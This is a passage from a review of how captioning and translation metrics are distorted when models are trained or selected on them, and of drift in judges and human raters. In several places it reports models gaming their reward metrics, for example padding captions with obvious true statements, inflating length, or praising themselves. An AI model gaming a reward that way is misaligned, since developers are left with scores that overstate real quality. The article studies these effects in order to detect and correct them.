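| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On OCRBench, rewarding correctness alone made captions slightly more accurate but much less informative, as Gemini's overall scores did. Rewarding completeness alone barely affected accuracy there but, oddly, also lowered the share of questions answered. On ChartQA, each reward alone improved both measures, so the table doesn't show that rewarding one quality always damages the other. *CCCaption* argues that a model needs both rewards, and combining them did lead to the most questions being answered on both collections.

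Across nine collections, training with both rewards raised the correctness score only from 70.2 to 70.6. The share of questions answered, on a partly different set of nine, rose from 50.1 to 52.8. The correctness check has weaknesses that may explain the small gain. A detailed caption can contain dozens of statements, so checking five leaves most of it unchecked. A model can also raise its share of true statements by adding obvious ones, such as that the sky is above the sea. Another copy of Qwen3-VL-2B, the model that *CCCaption* trains, judges correctness. If the captioning model mistakes a dog for a cat, the judge may well make the same mistake and reward the caption.

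## Ranking models with the metric they were trained on

Once a developer has trained a captioning model on a metric, the metric is no longer a fair way to compare that model with others. Training pushes the model towards captions that the metric overrates, which gives it an advantage over models that weren't trained on the metric.

Suppose people would score model A's captions 0.58 on average and model B's 0.62, and a metric reproduces both averages exactly. A's developer then trains A on the metric, and A's metric score rises by 0.08. Better captions account for 0.02 of the rise, and errors in the metric that A now exploits account for 0.06. The table also includes two metrics not used in training. The related metric shares half of the exploited errors, and the unrelated metric shares none.

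| | People | Training metric | Related metric | Unrelated metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before training | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A after training | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Training did improve A, so its developer can truthfully report progress. But people would still put A behind B, while the training metric puts it 0.04 ahead and the related metric 0.01 ahead. If training inflates a score by g, the better model's true lead is d, and a second metric shares a fraction s of the inflation, the second metric picks the wrong model whenever

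s × g > d

In this example, that means any metric that shares more than a third of the inflation. Training B on the metric too would make the comparison fair only if training inflated both models' scores equally.

### Metric interference in translation

The most direct measurements come from machine translation. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, and indirect when it influences the model through training data or reward.

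To study indirect interference, researchers trained four copies of a small language model, each on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of ten million. One copy was trained on a random sample, and each of the other three on the pairs that a different metric scored highest. Each of these three metrics gave its best score to the copy trained on the pairs it had selected. Nearly all the metrics in the study scored filtered data above random data, so filtering probably helped, but the scores can't show which filter was best.

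To test direct interference, a translation model generated 20 candidate translations for each sentence, and a metric selected one, using the other candidates as stand-in references. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese translation. COMET, BLEURT and xCOMET are learned metrics, while chrF, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference.

| Metric that picked the translation | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
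|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's default output) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. A COMET gain of that size would normally mean a better than 90 percent chance that people prefer the new system, but that conversion no longer holds when COMET was used to choose the translations. The lower chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse either, because people in earlier studies preferred translations chosen this way, and overlap metrics such as chrF can give a good paraphrase a lower score.

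The distortion came from a minority of sentences. When Pombal and colleagues compared a large and a small version of the model without using a metric to pick the output, COMET and chrF scores changed in the same direction for more than 70 percent of sentences. When they used COMET to pick the output, that fell to about 63 percent, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF did not.

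Picking translations by one metric also distorted the scores of related metrics. At the sentence level, picking by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in much the same way as picking by COMET, though less strongly. Language-model judges showed the same pattern on Chinese-to-English translation. Picking translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06. Ratings from a second judge, InstructScore, also rose slightly, while COMET and chrF scores fell.

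A 2024 translation competition shows how this can affect a ranking. One entry, Tower-v2, used COMET to pick its translations. The organisers' automatic ranking used two other metrics, MetricX and the COMET-related CometKiwi. It still put Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not put it first in all of them.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) took more precautions. It used CometKiwi only to pick translations, evaluated them with five other metrics, and had people rate the English-to-Japanese output. The human ratings were still needed because one of the five metrics, xCOMET, is from the same family as CometKiwi.

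### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the affected metric. Their method, MintAdjust, works as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Fit a model that predicts the COMET score from the other metrics' scores.
3. For the system that did use COMET, replace its real COMET scores with the predicted ones.

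The prediction estimates the score COMET would have given if its usual relationship with the other metrics still held. Interference may also have inflated some of those metrics, which would make the estimate less reliable.

Pombal and colleagues tested it on pairs of competition systems that included Tower-v2. They scored each metric on how closely its judgments, and its confidence in them, matched those of human raters, with 1 being a perfect match.

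| | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

The correction barely helped. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but Pombal and colleagues found it by comparing many versions on the same test.

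Uncorrected COMET did at least as well as the metrics that weren't used to pick the translations, and chrF, the metric least related to COMET, did by far the worst. An evaluator therefore has to be accurate as well as independent. In the two-model example, the unrelated metric ranked the models correctly only because it had no errors of its own.

### The same problem in captioning

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to captions. A translation has to convey one particular sentence, whereas two good captions can describe different parts of a picture, so overlap with a reference is weaker evidence of quality. Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They expect indirect interference to distort scores less than direct interference does, but reinforcement learning can change a model's output much more than choosing among 20 candidates does.

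CLIPScore, PAC-S++ and Polos all build on CLIP, and Polos, DENEB and Pearl were trained on overlapping collections of ratings. A developer who trains a model on one of these metrics and tests it on another may therefore be testing with a related metric, as in the first table.

Huang and colleagues trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for captioning, using different rewards, including ROUGE, and scored all the copies with several metrics. They also used GPT-4.1, which was not the source of any reward, to compare each copy's captions with the starting model's.

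| Reward | ROUGE | BLEU | METEOR | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.2 | 8.1 | 18.3 | |
| ROUGE | 24.7 | 9.5 | 18.7 | 59.6% |
| Judge's rating, no reference | 23.6 | 7.6 | 19.9 | 66.2% |
| Judge's rating, with reference | 22.5 | 6.6 | 20.3 | 67.2% |
| RubiCap's rubrics | 23.7 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 70.8% |

ROUGE and BLEU, another word-overlap metric, ranked the ROUGE-trained copy first, while GPT-4.1 and METEOR ranked it last of the four trained copies. As with model A, training improved the model, but the training metric ranked the rewards in reverse order. A two-billion-parameter model trained on other captions did not improve at all, even though its ROUGE score rose from 27.0 to 28.1. GPT-4.1 preferred its new captions in only 40.8 percent of comparisons.

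### One model in several roles

Studies that train models on a judge's scores seldom report that reward as their main result, but training and evaluation can overlap in less obvious ways. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training captions and references, gave the rewards and counted the errors in the test captions, although people wrote the references for that test.

The experts agreed with 87 percent of Gemini's decisions, but they checked only labels that Gemini had produced, so the figure doesn't cover errors that Gemini missed. Suppose an average caption has two errors that Gemini can detect and one that it can't. If training removes one detectable error and adds one undetectable error, Gemini's count falls from two to one while the true number stays at three.

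A second judge could expose this if it had different blind spots. GPT-5.2's and Gemini's counts for the same captions had a rank correlation of 0.537 for invented details and 0.334 for omissions. *ClaimDiff-RL* concludes that its main findings don't depend on a single judge. The agreement suggests that both judges are measuring something real, but 0.334 is low for a study whose central claim is a trade-off between inventions and omissions. A correlation across captions also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would rank the rewards as Gemini does.

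The stronger evidence comes from a public captioning benchmark, where the model trained on the relative reward scored higher than Gemini at counting objects (49.8 against 48.5) and at describing where they are (64.2 against 62.8). The model is unlikely to have surpassed Gemini just by learning its preferences.

### The same reader in training and testing

CapRL's reward and the Prism test both have a language model answer questions from captions. Xing and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for both, but fine-tuned it further for Prism. The questions were different, so CapRL can't have learned the answers. But it may have learned to write in a way that suits Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for instance in lists that a small model can search easily.

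CapRL did less well in other evaluations. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 chose CapRL's captions over the starting model's in 59.4 percent of comparisons on one set of 500 pictures and 45.4 percent on another. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test for CapRL and a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. CapRL scored higher on Prism (66.6 against 64.7) but lower on DCScore (59.5 against 65.7). The models' order therefore depended on the kind of test, although this isn't a controlled comparison because they have different origins.

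### The same recipe with different models

Ye and colleagues used different judges for evaluation and training. Their metric, DCScore, uses GPT-4o to check each statement in a caption, while their training method, FeedQuill, uses several open models for the same check. FeedQuill trains one reward model to favour captions with a larger share of correct statements and another to favour captions with more statements, then adds the two rewards.

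On DeCapBench, the paper's benchmark based on DCScore, FeedQuill raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 43.5 to 55.7, above GPT-4o's 53.4. GPT-4o checked the captions, so any bias toward its own captions would have worked against FeedQuill. On WildVision, a test of general conversation about pictures, the trained model scored 59.6 and GPT-4o scored 89.4, so its lead in captioning did not extend to this broader task.

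The overlap lies in what both procedures reward. If M is the number of statements in the human caption, q the number of those that the new caption covers and x the number of true statements it adds, DCScore's recall is

(q + x) / (M + x)

A caption that covers 10 of 20 human statements has a recall of 0.50. If it adds 20 true details that the human caption leaves out, its recall rises to 30/40 = 0.75, although it still misses the same 10 statements. FeedQuill's second reward, which is for making more statements, encourages such additions. In an experiment with an older model, rewarding accuracy alone raised the benchmark score from 24.5 to 25.2, while adding the second reward raised it to 34.5.

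On CHAIR, which checks the objects in a caption against labelled pictures, the share of that model's captions with an invented object fell from 47.8 to 5.1 percent, so the extra statements were not simply made up. FeedQuill's captions seem more accurate as well as longer, but DeCapBench can't show whether readers want the extra length.

### Using the captions for something else

A more independent test is to train other models on the captions. Xing and colleagues pretrained new vision-language models on captions from CapRL and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. To rule out the effect of better pictures, they also rewrote the captions of two existing collections and kept the pictures. The average score rose from 56.7 to 58.7 with one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the other.

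Captions from CapRL also gave better results when the new model combined CLIP with a language model from outside the Qwen family, so the benefit isn't limited to language models like the one used in the reward. But the gains were uneven. With the second collection, the score rose 5.6 points on infographics and fell 0.2 on GQA, a test about photographs. The main comparison was with older caption collections, not with captions from models trained on other rewards, so it shows that CapRL's captions are useful but not that question answering is the best reward.

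This kind of test also distinguishes poorly between captioning models. Huang and colleagues pretrained models on captions from their 3- and 7-billion-parameter RubiCap models, and the resulting average scores were almost identical, at 43.0 and 43.2. But GPT-4.1 chose the smaller RubiCap model's captions over those of human experts 42.8 percent of the time, and the larger one's 67.4 percent of the time.

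### Checking the captions with people

Lu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model, VCap, with a judge that compares each caption with a reference and checks disagreements against the picture. They then had annotators examine captions that VCap and four much larger models wrote for 500 pictures. For every pair of captions, another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, listed possible omissions and errors. An automatic filter removed obvious mistakes from the lists, and the annotators decided which of the remaining problems were real.

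| Captioning model | Words per caption | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors | Mean rank, people | Mean rank, VCap's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 | 2.27 | 1.46 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 4,289 | 442 | 2.85 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 | 2.81 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 | 3.58 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 | 3.47 | 4.21 |

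The human check confirmed only 59 percent of the proposed omissions and 44 percent of the proposed errors. Before the check, Seed appeared to have far more errors than VCap (1,429 against 993), but afterwards it had slightly fewer.

People and the reward both ranked VCap first, which is good evidence that the training worked. But VCap's lead over Gemini was much larger under the reward, at 1.96 places compared with 0.54 in the human ranking. Noise in the human ranks could explain part of that difference, because it pulls every average towards 3. Caption length could also be a cause, since the reward's ranking of the five models exactly matches their order by caption length and the human ranking does not.

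For individual captions, the reward agreed with the human ranking in 61.1 percent of comparisons. Lu and colleagues compared this with a chance level of 50 percent, but they counted ties as agreement. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, random guessing would agree 60 percent of the time.

The annotators worked for the developers. They judged individual statements rather than whole captions, so they weren't asked whether a 1,500-word caption was better to read than a 450-word one. They could only count errors that Qwen3-VL-235B had listed.

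### Grades of independence

The table orders evaluators by how much they share with the training reward, from the least independent to the most.

| Evaluator | Example | What a high score may still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The same metric | ROUGE after training on ROUGE | Anything the metric overrates |
| The same underlying model | Gemini's error counts in *ClaimDiff-RL*; Prism for CapRL | That model's blind spots and reading habits |
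| The same family or recipe | BLEU after training on ROUGE; DCScore for FeedQuill | Shared preferences, such as one for more statements |
| A downstream task | Pretraining on CapRL's captions | Whatever helps that task, even if readers don't want it |
| People | The annotation of VCap's captions | What the annotators saw and were asked |

A study can use several grades at once, so some of its claims may have more support than others. RubiCap's claim to beat larger models is supported by people and by judges from both inside and outside the model families involved in its training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contributed to its rubrics. Three OpenAI judges ranked the seven-billion-parameter RubiCap model first against larger models, and so did Claude Sonnet 5, whose family had no part in the training. Expert annotators also chose its captions over those of a 72-billion-parameter model in 61 percent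 of comparisons.

There is less evidence at this size that rubrics are a better reward than a judge's overall rating. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-4.1, which favoured the rubric-trained model by 3.6 percentage points against the starting model and by 6.4 against human experts. Preferences that GPT-4.1 shares with GPT-5 might explain gaps that small. The annotators saw no captions from models trained on ratings.

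## What can drift: captions, metrics and human standards

A metric that matched human judgments in its designers' tests may no longer match them two years later, even if nobody has trained a model on it. This drift can happen because models write different captions, the metric changes, or people judge captions differently. To tell these causes apart, a developer can return to old captions that people have already judged and the metric has already scored.

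| What changed | The metric's scores for old captions | People's ratings of old captions | Agreement on new captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captions | Same as before | Same as before | Lower |
| The metric | Different | Same as before | May rise or fall |
| The people | Same as before | Different | May rise or fall |

Several of these changes can happen at once. Training on a metric also changes the captions, as it did when models learned to praise themselves in theirs.

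### New captions, old metrics

Researchers validated most caption metrics on short captions. COCO captions average ten words, and Cheng and colleagues consider them clearly outdated for testing current models. VCap's captions averaged about 1,500 words.

CLIPScore can't process an average VCap caption in full, because CLIP accepts only 77 tokens. Two of them mark the start and end of the text, and the other 75 hold roughly 55 English words, less than 4 percent of the caption. Replacing the rest with unrelated text wouldn't change the score, so a model trained on CLIPScore would get no reward for anything it wrote after that point.

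In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit while choosing captioning models for a collection of 104 million images. They showed annotators an image with two captions from a pool of five sources: the original web text and four models. They let annotators choose one caption, both or neither. They then ranked the sources by these votes and compared the ranking with the average image-text similarity of each source's captions.

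People preferred the long captions by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3-8B to the web text and to the short captions by Florence-2. LongCLIP and Jina-CLIP-v2, which accept longer texts, also gave the long captions higher similarity scores. The original CLIP's scores matched the human ranking poorly, and Aubin and colleagues recommend against using it for long captions.

The truncation is certain, but this is weak evidence that the models that can read longer captions are good metrics. With only five sources, a metric that simply favoured length could have produced a similar ranking. The annotators also had about 50 hours for a pool of 5,000 images and were told to stop when the time ran out. Covering the whole pool would have left 36 seconds per comparison, a quarter of the time CapArena's annotators took.

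CLIPScore probably has other problems with long captions besides truncation. A metric that leaves out most of each caption should rank models roughly at random, but in CapArena CLIPScore ranked them largely in reverse. A longer text window also wouldn't help CLIP detect a single false noun, which probably changes the embedding of a 200-word caption even less than that of a ten-word one.

### The widening gap in image generation

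The best measurements of this kind of drift come from image generation, where a model makes an image from a text prompt and a metric checks whether the two match. GenEval, a popular benchmark, has 553 prompts such as "a dining table". It finds objects with a detector trained on COCO photographs and identifies their colours with CLIP. When it came out in 2023, its results matched human judgments on 83 percent of images.

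*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested GenEval again on eight image generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total. The table lists the older Stable Diffusion models first. Its last column, which is not from the paper, shows the gap that would appear if GenEval had always misjudged 17 percent of images.

| Image generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | Gap with a constant error rate |
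|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

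The GenEval score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models but 17.7 points below it for Gemini. The improvement claimed for a new model on this benchmark is often only 2 or 3 points. The gap also moved Gemini from first place in the human ranking to third in the GenEval ranking, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the images. The COCO photographs that trained the detector usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them, and newer generators draw tables in other ways. But much of the gap could have appeared even if GenEval judged new images as accurately as old ones. Suppose it misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad images, and people accept a fraction h of a model's images. Then

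human score − GenEval score = e × (2h − 1)

When h is about one half, wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted images cancel out. When nearly all images are good, nearly all mistakes are wrong rejections, so the gap approaches e. With e at 17 percent, the rate implied by GenEval's original test, the formula gives gaps of roughly the right size. GenEval's scores have drifted from human scores, but the gap alone doesn't show that GenEval has become worse at judging individual images.

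A second experiment gives better evidence of that. Kamath and colleagues used VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether an image shows the prompt and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. They ran it with three Qwen models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. For each, they calculated the chance that a correct image would outscore an incorrect one, which doesn't depend on how many images are correct. All three did well on images from generators released before them and progressively worse on images from those released afterwards. Even if newer images are harder to judge, that wouldn't explain why the decline began later for the newer Qwen models.

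Splitting the task into parts seemed to reduce drift. Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues' proposed metric, uses a separate question to check each object, attribute and relation in the prompt, then combines the probabilities. Its accuracy fell less on newer generators, although they warn that it may drift over a longer period. Its scores were already furthest from human scores for the best generator, Gemini, at 44.6 against 31.0. Claim-by-claim caption metrics such as DCScore work similarly and might resist drift for the same reason, but this experiment didn't test them.

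### Judges that companies update or retire

BLEU gives a caption the same score today as it did in 2002, but a judge that runs on a company's servers may not, because the company can change or withdraw the model. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one fixed version, while an undated name can refer to a newer model from one month to the next. In either case, if identical captions get scores that differ by more than the judge's ordinary randomness, that is a sign that the judge has changed.

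Most researchers will soon be unable to reproduce a CapArena-Auto score with the original judge, GPT-4o, because OpenAI is shutting the model down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026 and scheduled the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to shut down on October 23. On November 18, it still listed two later versions as usable, but they will shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI announced this on October 14, 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

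GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the substitutes that Huang and colleagues and *ReflectCAP* used, will become unavailable on the same day. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all of these models, but it is not necessarily a good judge. It agreed least with voters in Han and Kim's chat study, although it may do better on captions with its reasoning turned on.

A new judge can be checked for agreement with the old one, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns that a chain of models checking one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgment. Comparing the new judge with CapArena's human votes is a more direct check, and those votes will still be available when GPT-4o is not. However, they cover only captions from 2024 and early 2025, so a judge could match them and still misjudge newer captions.

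Kamath and colleagues recommend open models as judges because GPT-4o is closed and keeps changing. Anyone can save an open model's weights and run the same version years later. This prevents the judge from changing, but the open Qwen models in their experiment still became less accurate as the images changed.

### How far scores move when the judge changes

Replacing a judge tends to change the level of the scores more than the ranking, as it did in *AVCap*. *The Wording Effect* (2026) found something similar with text benchmarks when it measured how rewording test problems changes language models' results. It used other models to rewrite the problems, validate the new versions and judge the answers. Changing which models filled these roles moved the average rate of negative changes by up to 11.9 percentage points, but the ranking of models by fragility stayed the same. The study did not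 check any of the judges against people.

*EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for generating images, reports a larger disagreement. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of its images that GenEval had rejected and accepted 190 of them, or 83.7 percent. GenEval's older components may be outdated, but a good image generator would also be expected to produce a high figure. If people accept 93 percent of a generator's images and GenEval misjudges 17 percent, about 73 percent of the rejected images will be good. The audit covered only rejected images, so it can't show how many images GenEval wrongly accepted.

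Replacing the judge that compares two captions can also shift the level of the scores. Suppose GPT-4o judges 600 comparisons, and a model wins 300, loses 180 and ties 120. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the model scores 20 per 100 comparisons. A new judge agrees on every win and loss but never declares a tie, and it gives the model two thirds of the former ties. The model now has 380 wins and 220 losses, so its score rises to 26.7 with the same captions. A paper that compared this score with older ones from GPT-4o would report an improvement that came entirely from the change of judge.

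The stable rankings in *AVCap* and *The Wording Effect* also don't guarantee that rankings will be stable elsewhere, since Han and Kim found that the choice of judge changed the ranking of chat models considerably.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Human standards are harder to track than software. If people complain that a chatbot has become worse, the company may have changed it, or people may have come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separated these explanations using votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that site compare two anonymous replies and can choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad.

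The study used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. These were either dated versions from a company or open models with fixed weights. Chen and colleagues left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model. They then fitted

chance of a "both are bad" vote = a constant for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The constant accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only how votes on the same pair changed over time. β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), while the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1 percent. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

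Preferences between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92 percent of the votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked one of the two replies had a trend of 0.00 (standard error 0.13). That share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, though the 2023 data include far fewer votes and a small set of early models.

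Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold. A voter rejects both replies if neither is good enough, and otherwise picks the better one. People judging captions could behave the same way. Someone used to one-line captions might choose "a dog plays with a frisbee" over "a dog outside". After a year of reading detailed descriptions, the same person might reject both, but still prefer the frisbee caption if forced to choose.

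### Did the voters really change?

A change in who votes probably doesn't explain the whole trend. Among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, votes from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. When votes on the same pair came from the same identifier more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points. Newcomers also started out harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Each identifier represents a network address, so some may cover several people.

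By August 2024, a typical model on the site had an expected score of about 78 percent against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 20.6 percent of all votes, slightly more than the 19.4 percent at the start. Seeing one strong model did not make the next vote harsher, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

The most serious alternative explanation is that people gave the chatbots harder prompts each month, which would make unchanged models fail more often. Allowing for the prompt's language, difficulty and length lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 for easy English prompts. But the data contained no prompt text, and the recorded features together explained just 2 percent of the variation in votes within a pair. Chen and colleagues calculated that unrecorded features would have to matter far more than the recorded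 ones to remove the trend. Rising standards are therefore the more likely explanation, although the evidence doesn't completely rule out harder prompts.

The trend also appeared in separate groups of models and in the periods between changes to the website. Across 28 versions of the analysis, it ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month and was statistically significant in all but one. The study can't establish whether voters raised their threshold or noticed more flaws. It ends in August 2024, so standards may have levelled off since.

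Most of the drift was shared across models, so Chen and colleagues could use votes on other models to remove it. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell 86 percent, from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This correction would work whether the cause was stricter voters or harder prompts, because both affect all models. It would also remove a real rise in what people need, so Chen and colleagues suggest reporting scores with and without the correction.

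### An evaluator fitted to one round of ratings

If people's ratings change, an evaluator fitted to old ratings may be less useful than it looks. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University:

1. Each researcher rated six AI-written research ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10.
2. The team fitted a language-model evaluator to these ratings.
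3. The evaluator chose six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100 that had supplied the first six.
4. After a median of 23 days, the researchers rated the new selection and, without being told, the same human-written idea again.

The AI-written ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting each person's change on that idea turns the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Without this comparison, the 0.29-point gain would normally count as evidence that the evaluator had helped.

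The study therefore found no lasting gain from the evaluator, but it didn't rule one out. The interval includes a gain larger than the uncorrected gain, and on average nearly half of the chosen ideas were the same in both rounds. The rise for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant either, so the title's claim that judgment drifts is stronger than the evidence supports. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's score had to change by more than 4.4 points to count confidently as a real change.

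The researchers' priorities seemed steadier than their scores, since the weight they gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly between rounds. Their ratings became slightly more generous, if they changed at all, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher. Anyone correcting for changing standards therefore can't assume in advance whether raters have become harsher or more generous.

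### Are metrics fitted to ratings more exposed?

These two studies suggest that caption metrics fitted to absolute ratings, such as Polos, DENEB and Pearl, are more vulnerable to changes in human standards than metrics based on pairwise choices. This is an inference, because the studies looked at chat replies and research ideas rather than captions.

The risk is greatest when a developer combines ratings from different years. Suppose an older model's caption deserves 0.60 and a newer model's deserves 0.70. In 2023, raters gave the older caption the 0.60 it deserved. By 2026, raters have become stricter and take 0.15 off every rating, so the newer caption gets 0.55 and ranks below the older one.

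| | Deserved rating | Year of rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model's caption | 0.60 | 2023 | 0.60 |
| Newer model's caption | 0.70 | 2026 | 0.55 |

A metric trained on both ratings would learn to score the older caption higher. People who compared the two side by side in either year would choose the newer one, so a metric trained on their choices would learn the right order. Rerating the older caption in 2026 would also reveal the problem, because it would then get 0.45.

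A fixed pass mark has a similar problem, because a developer who keeps only captions that score above 0.7 on a metric fitted in 2023 would be applying 2023 standards. But if all the ratings in a test set come from the same period, a uniform shift in standards doesn't change the order of the captions, so Kendall's tau stays the same. A published tau therefore can't show whether standards have moved since.

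Pairwise choices can drift too, because people may change their minds about what makes a caption good. Someone who is impressed by long captions at first may later tire of them and start choosing the shorter of two. A metric trained on the old choices would then get the order of captions wrong as well as the level of their scores. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions against assuming that either pairwise or absolute scoring is robust without testing it in the intended setting.

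The two captioning studies with pairwise votes can't show whether human standards change over time. CapArena collected all its votes between October 2024 and February 2025, and its annotators couldn't mark both captions as bad. Aubin and colleagues let annotators answer "neither", the closest equivalent to Chatbot Arena's "both are bad", but they discarded those votes when calculating the ranking. They also don't report asking people to judge the same captions again later.

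## Tests that would reveal drift

Detecting drift in a caption metric takes at least two rounds of human judgments, with some captions repeated and others new, because a single round measures the metric's agreement with people at only one time. The table lists six checks for a developer who uses a metric both to rank models and to train them.

| Check | What the developer does | What it can reveal |
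|---|---|---|
| Frozen anchor set | Has people and the metric judge the same old captions in every period | A changed metric or changed human standards |
| Fresh comparisons | Has people judge captions from the newest models | Lower agreement on new captions |
| Gap for each model | Subtracts the model's win rate under human votes from its win rate under the metric | Bias towards particular models, such as those trained on the metric |
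| Held-out evaluators | Scores the models with metrics that played no part in training or choosing them | Gains that exist only on the training metric |
| Training checkpoints | Has people and the metric judge captions from several stages of one training run | The point where over-optimisation begins |
| Stress test | Trains a small model on the metric for far too long and reads its captions | Flaws that other models could exploit |

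An anchor set could be a few hundred images, each shown with the same two captions every time. Annotators' judgments can change just because the question is worded differently, so the instructions have to stay the same, and annotators shouldn't know which pairs are old. If a metric uses reference captions, those have to stay the same too.

Chen and colleagues recommend fixed reference items for chatbot evaluation because they found that voters' standards had risen. Seventeen of 18 frequently judged models appeared to get worse when tracked individually, although none had changed. Users' prompts still varied, so Chen and colleagues suggest fixed prompts with fixed answers as a stricter reference. They also propose asking people both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. For captions, the two questions would distinguish a change in taste from a higher standard for what is acceptable.

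The anchors have to vary as much as the captions the metric will score. A set of one-line captions can't show that people have grown tired of long ones. The anchors should also include known flaws, such as repetition, self-praise and a wrong noun in an otherwise good sentence.

For the fresh comparisons, people choose between a new model's caption and one from a fixed opponent, and the metric judges the same pairs. The opponent stays fixed because win rates are relative. If the new models were compared with one another, every win the metric wrongly gave to one would count as a loss for another, and a model that had not exploited the metric would look underrated.

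The gap can also change when nothing is wrong. Random errors in the metric pull a model's win rate towards 50 percent, so the metric appears to underrate a model more as it moves further ahead of its opponent. Using an opponent of similar strength keeps this effect small. When the models become much stronger than the opponent, the developer can add a stronger one and use both for one period, so that earlier and later results can be compared.

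A held-out evaluator can reveal drift only if it isn't used to train or select the model. A developer who uses one to pick the best of 200 saved versions of a model has optimised against it, and needs another for the final comparison.

Comparing checkpoints shows when to stop training. In this invented example, people and the metric both compare captions from four checkpoints with the starting model's captions.

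| Training step | Win rate under the metric | Win rate under human votes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 57% |
| 400 | 68% | 62% |
| 600 | 74% | 61% |
| 800 | 79% | 54% |

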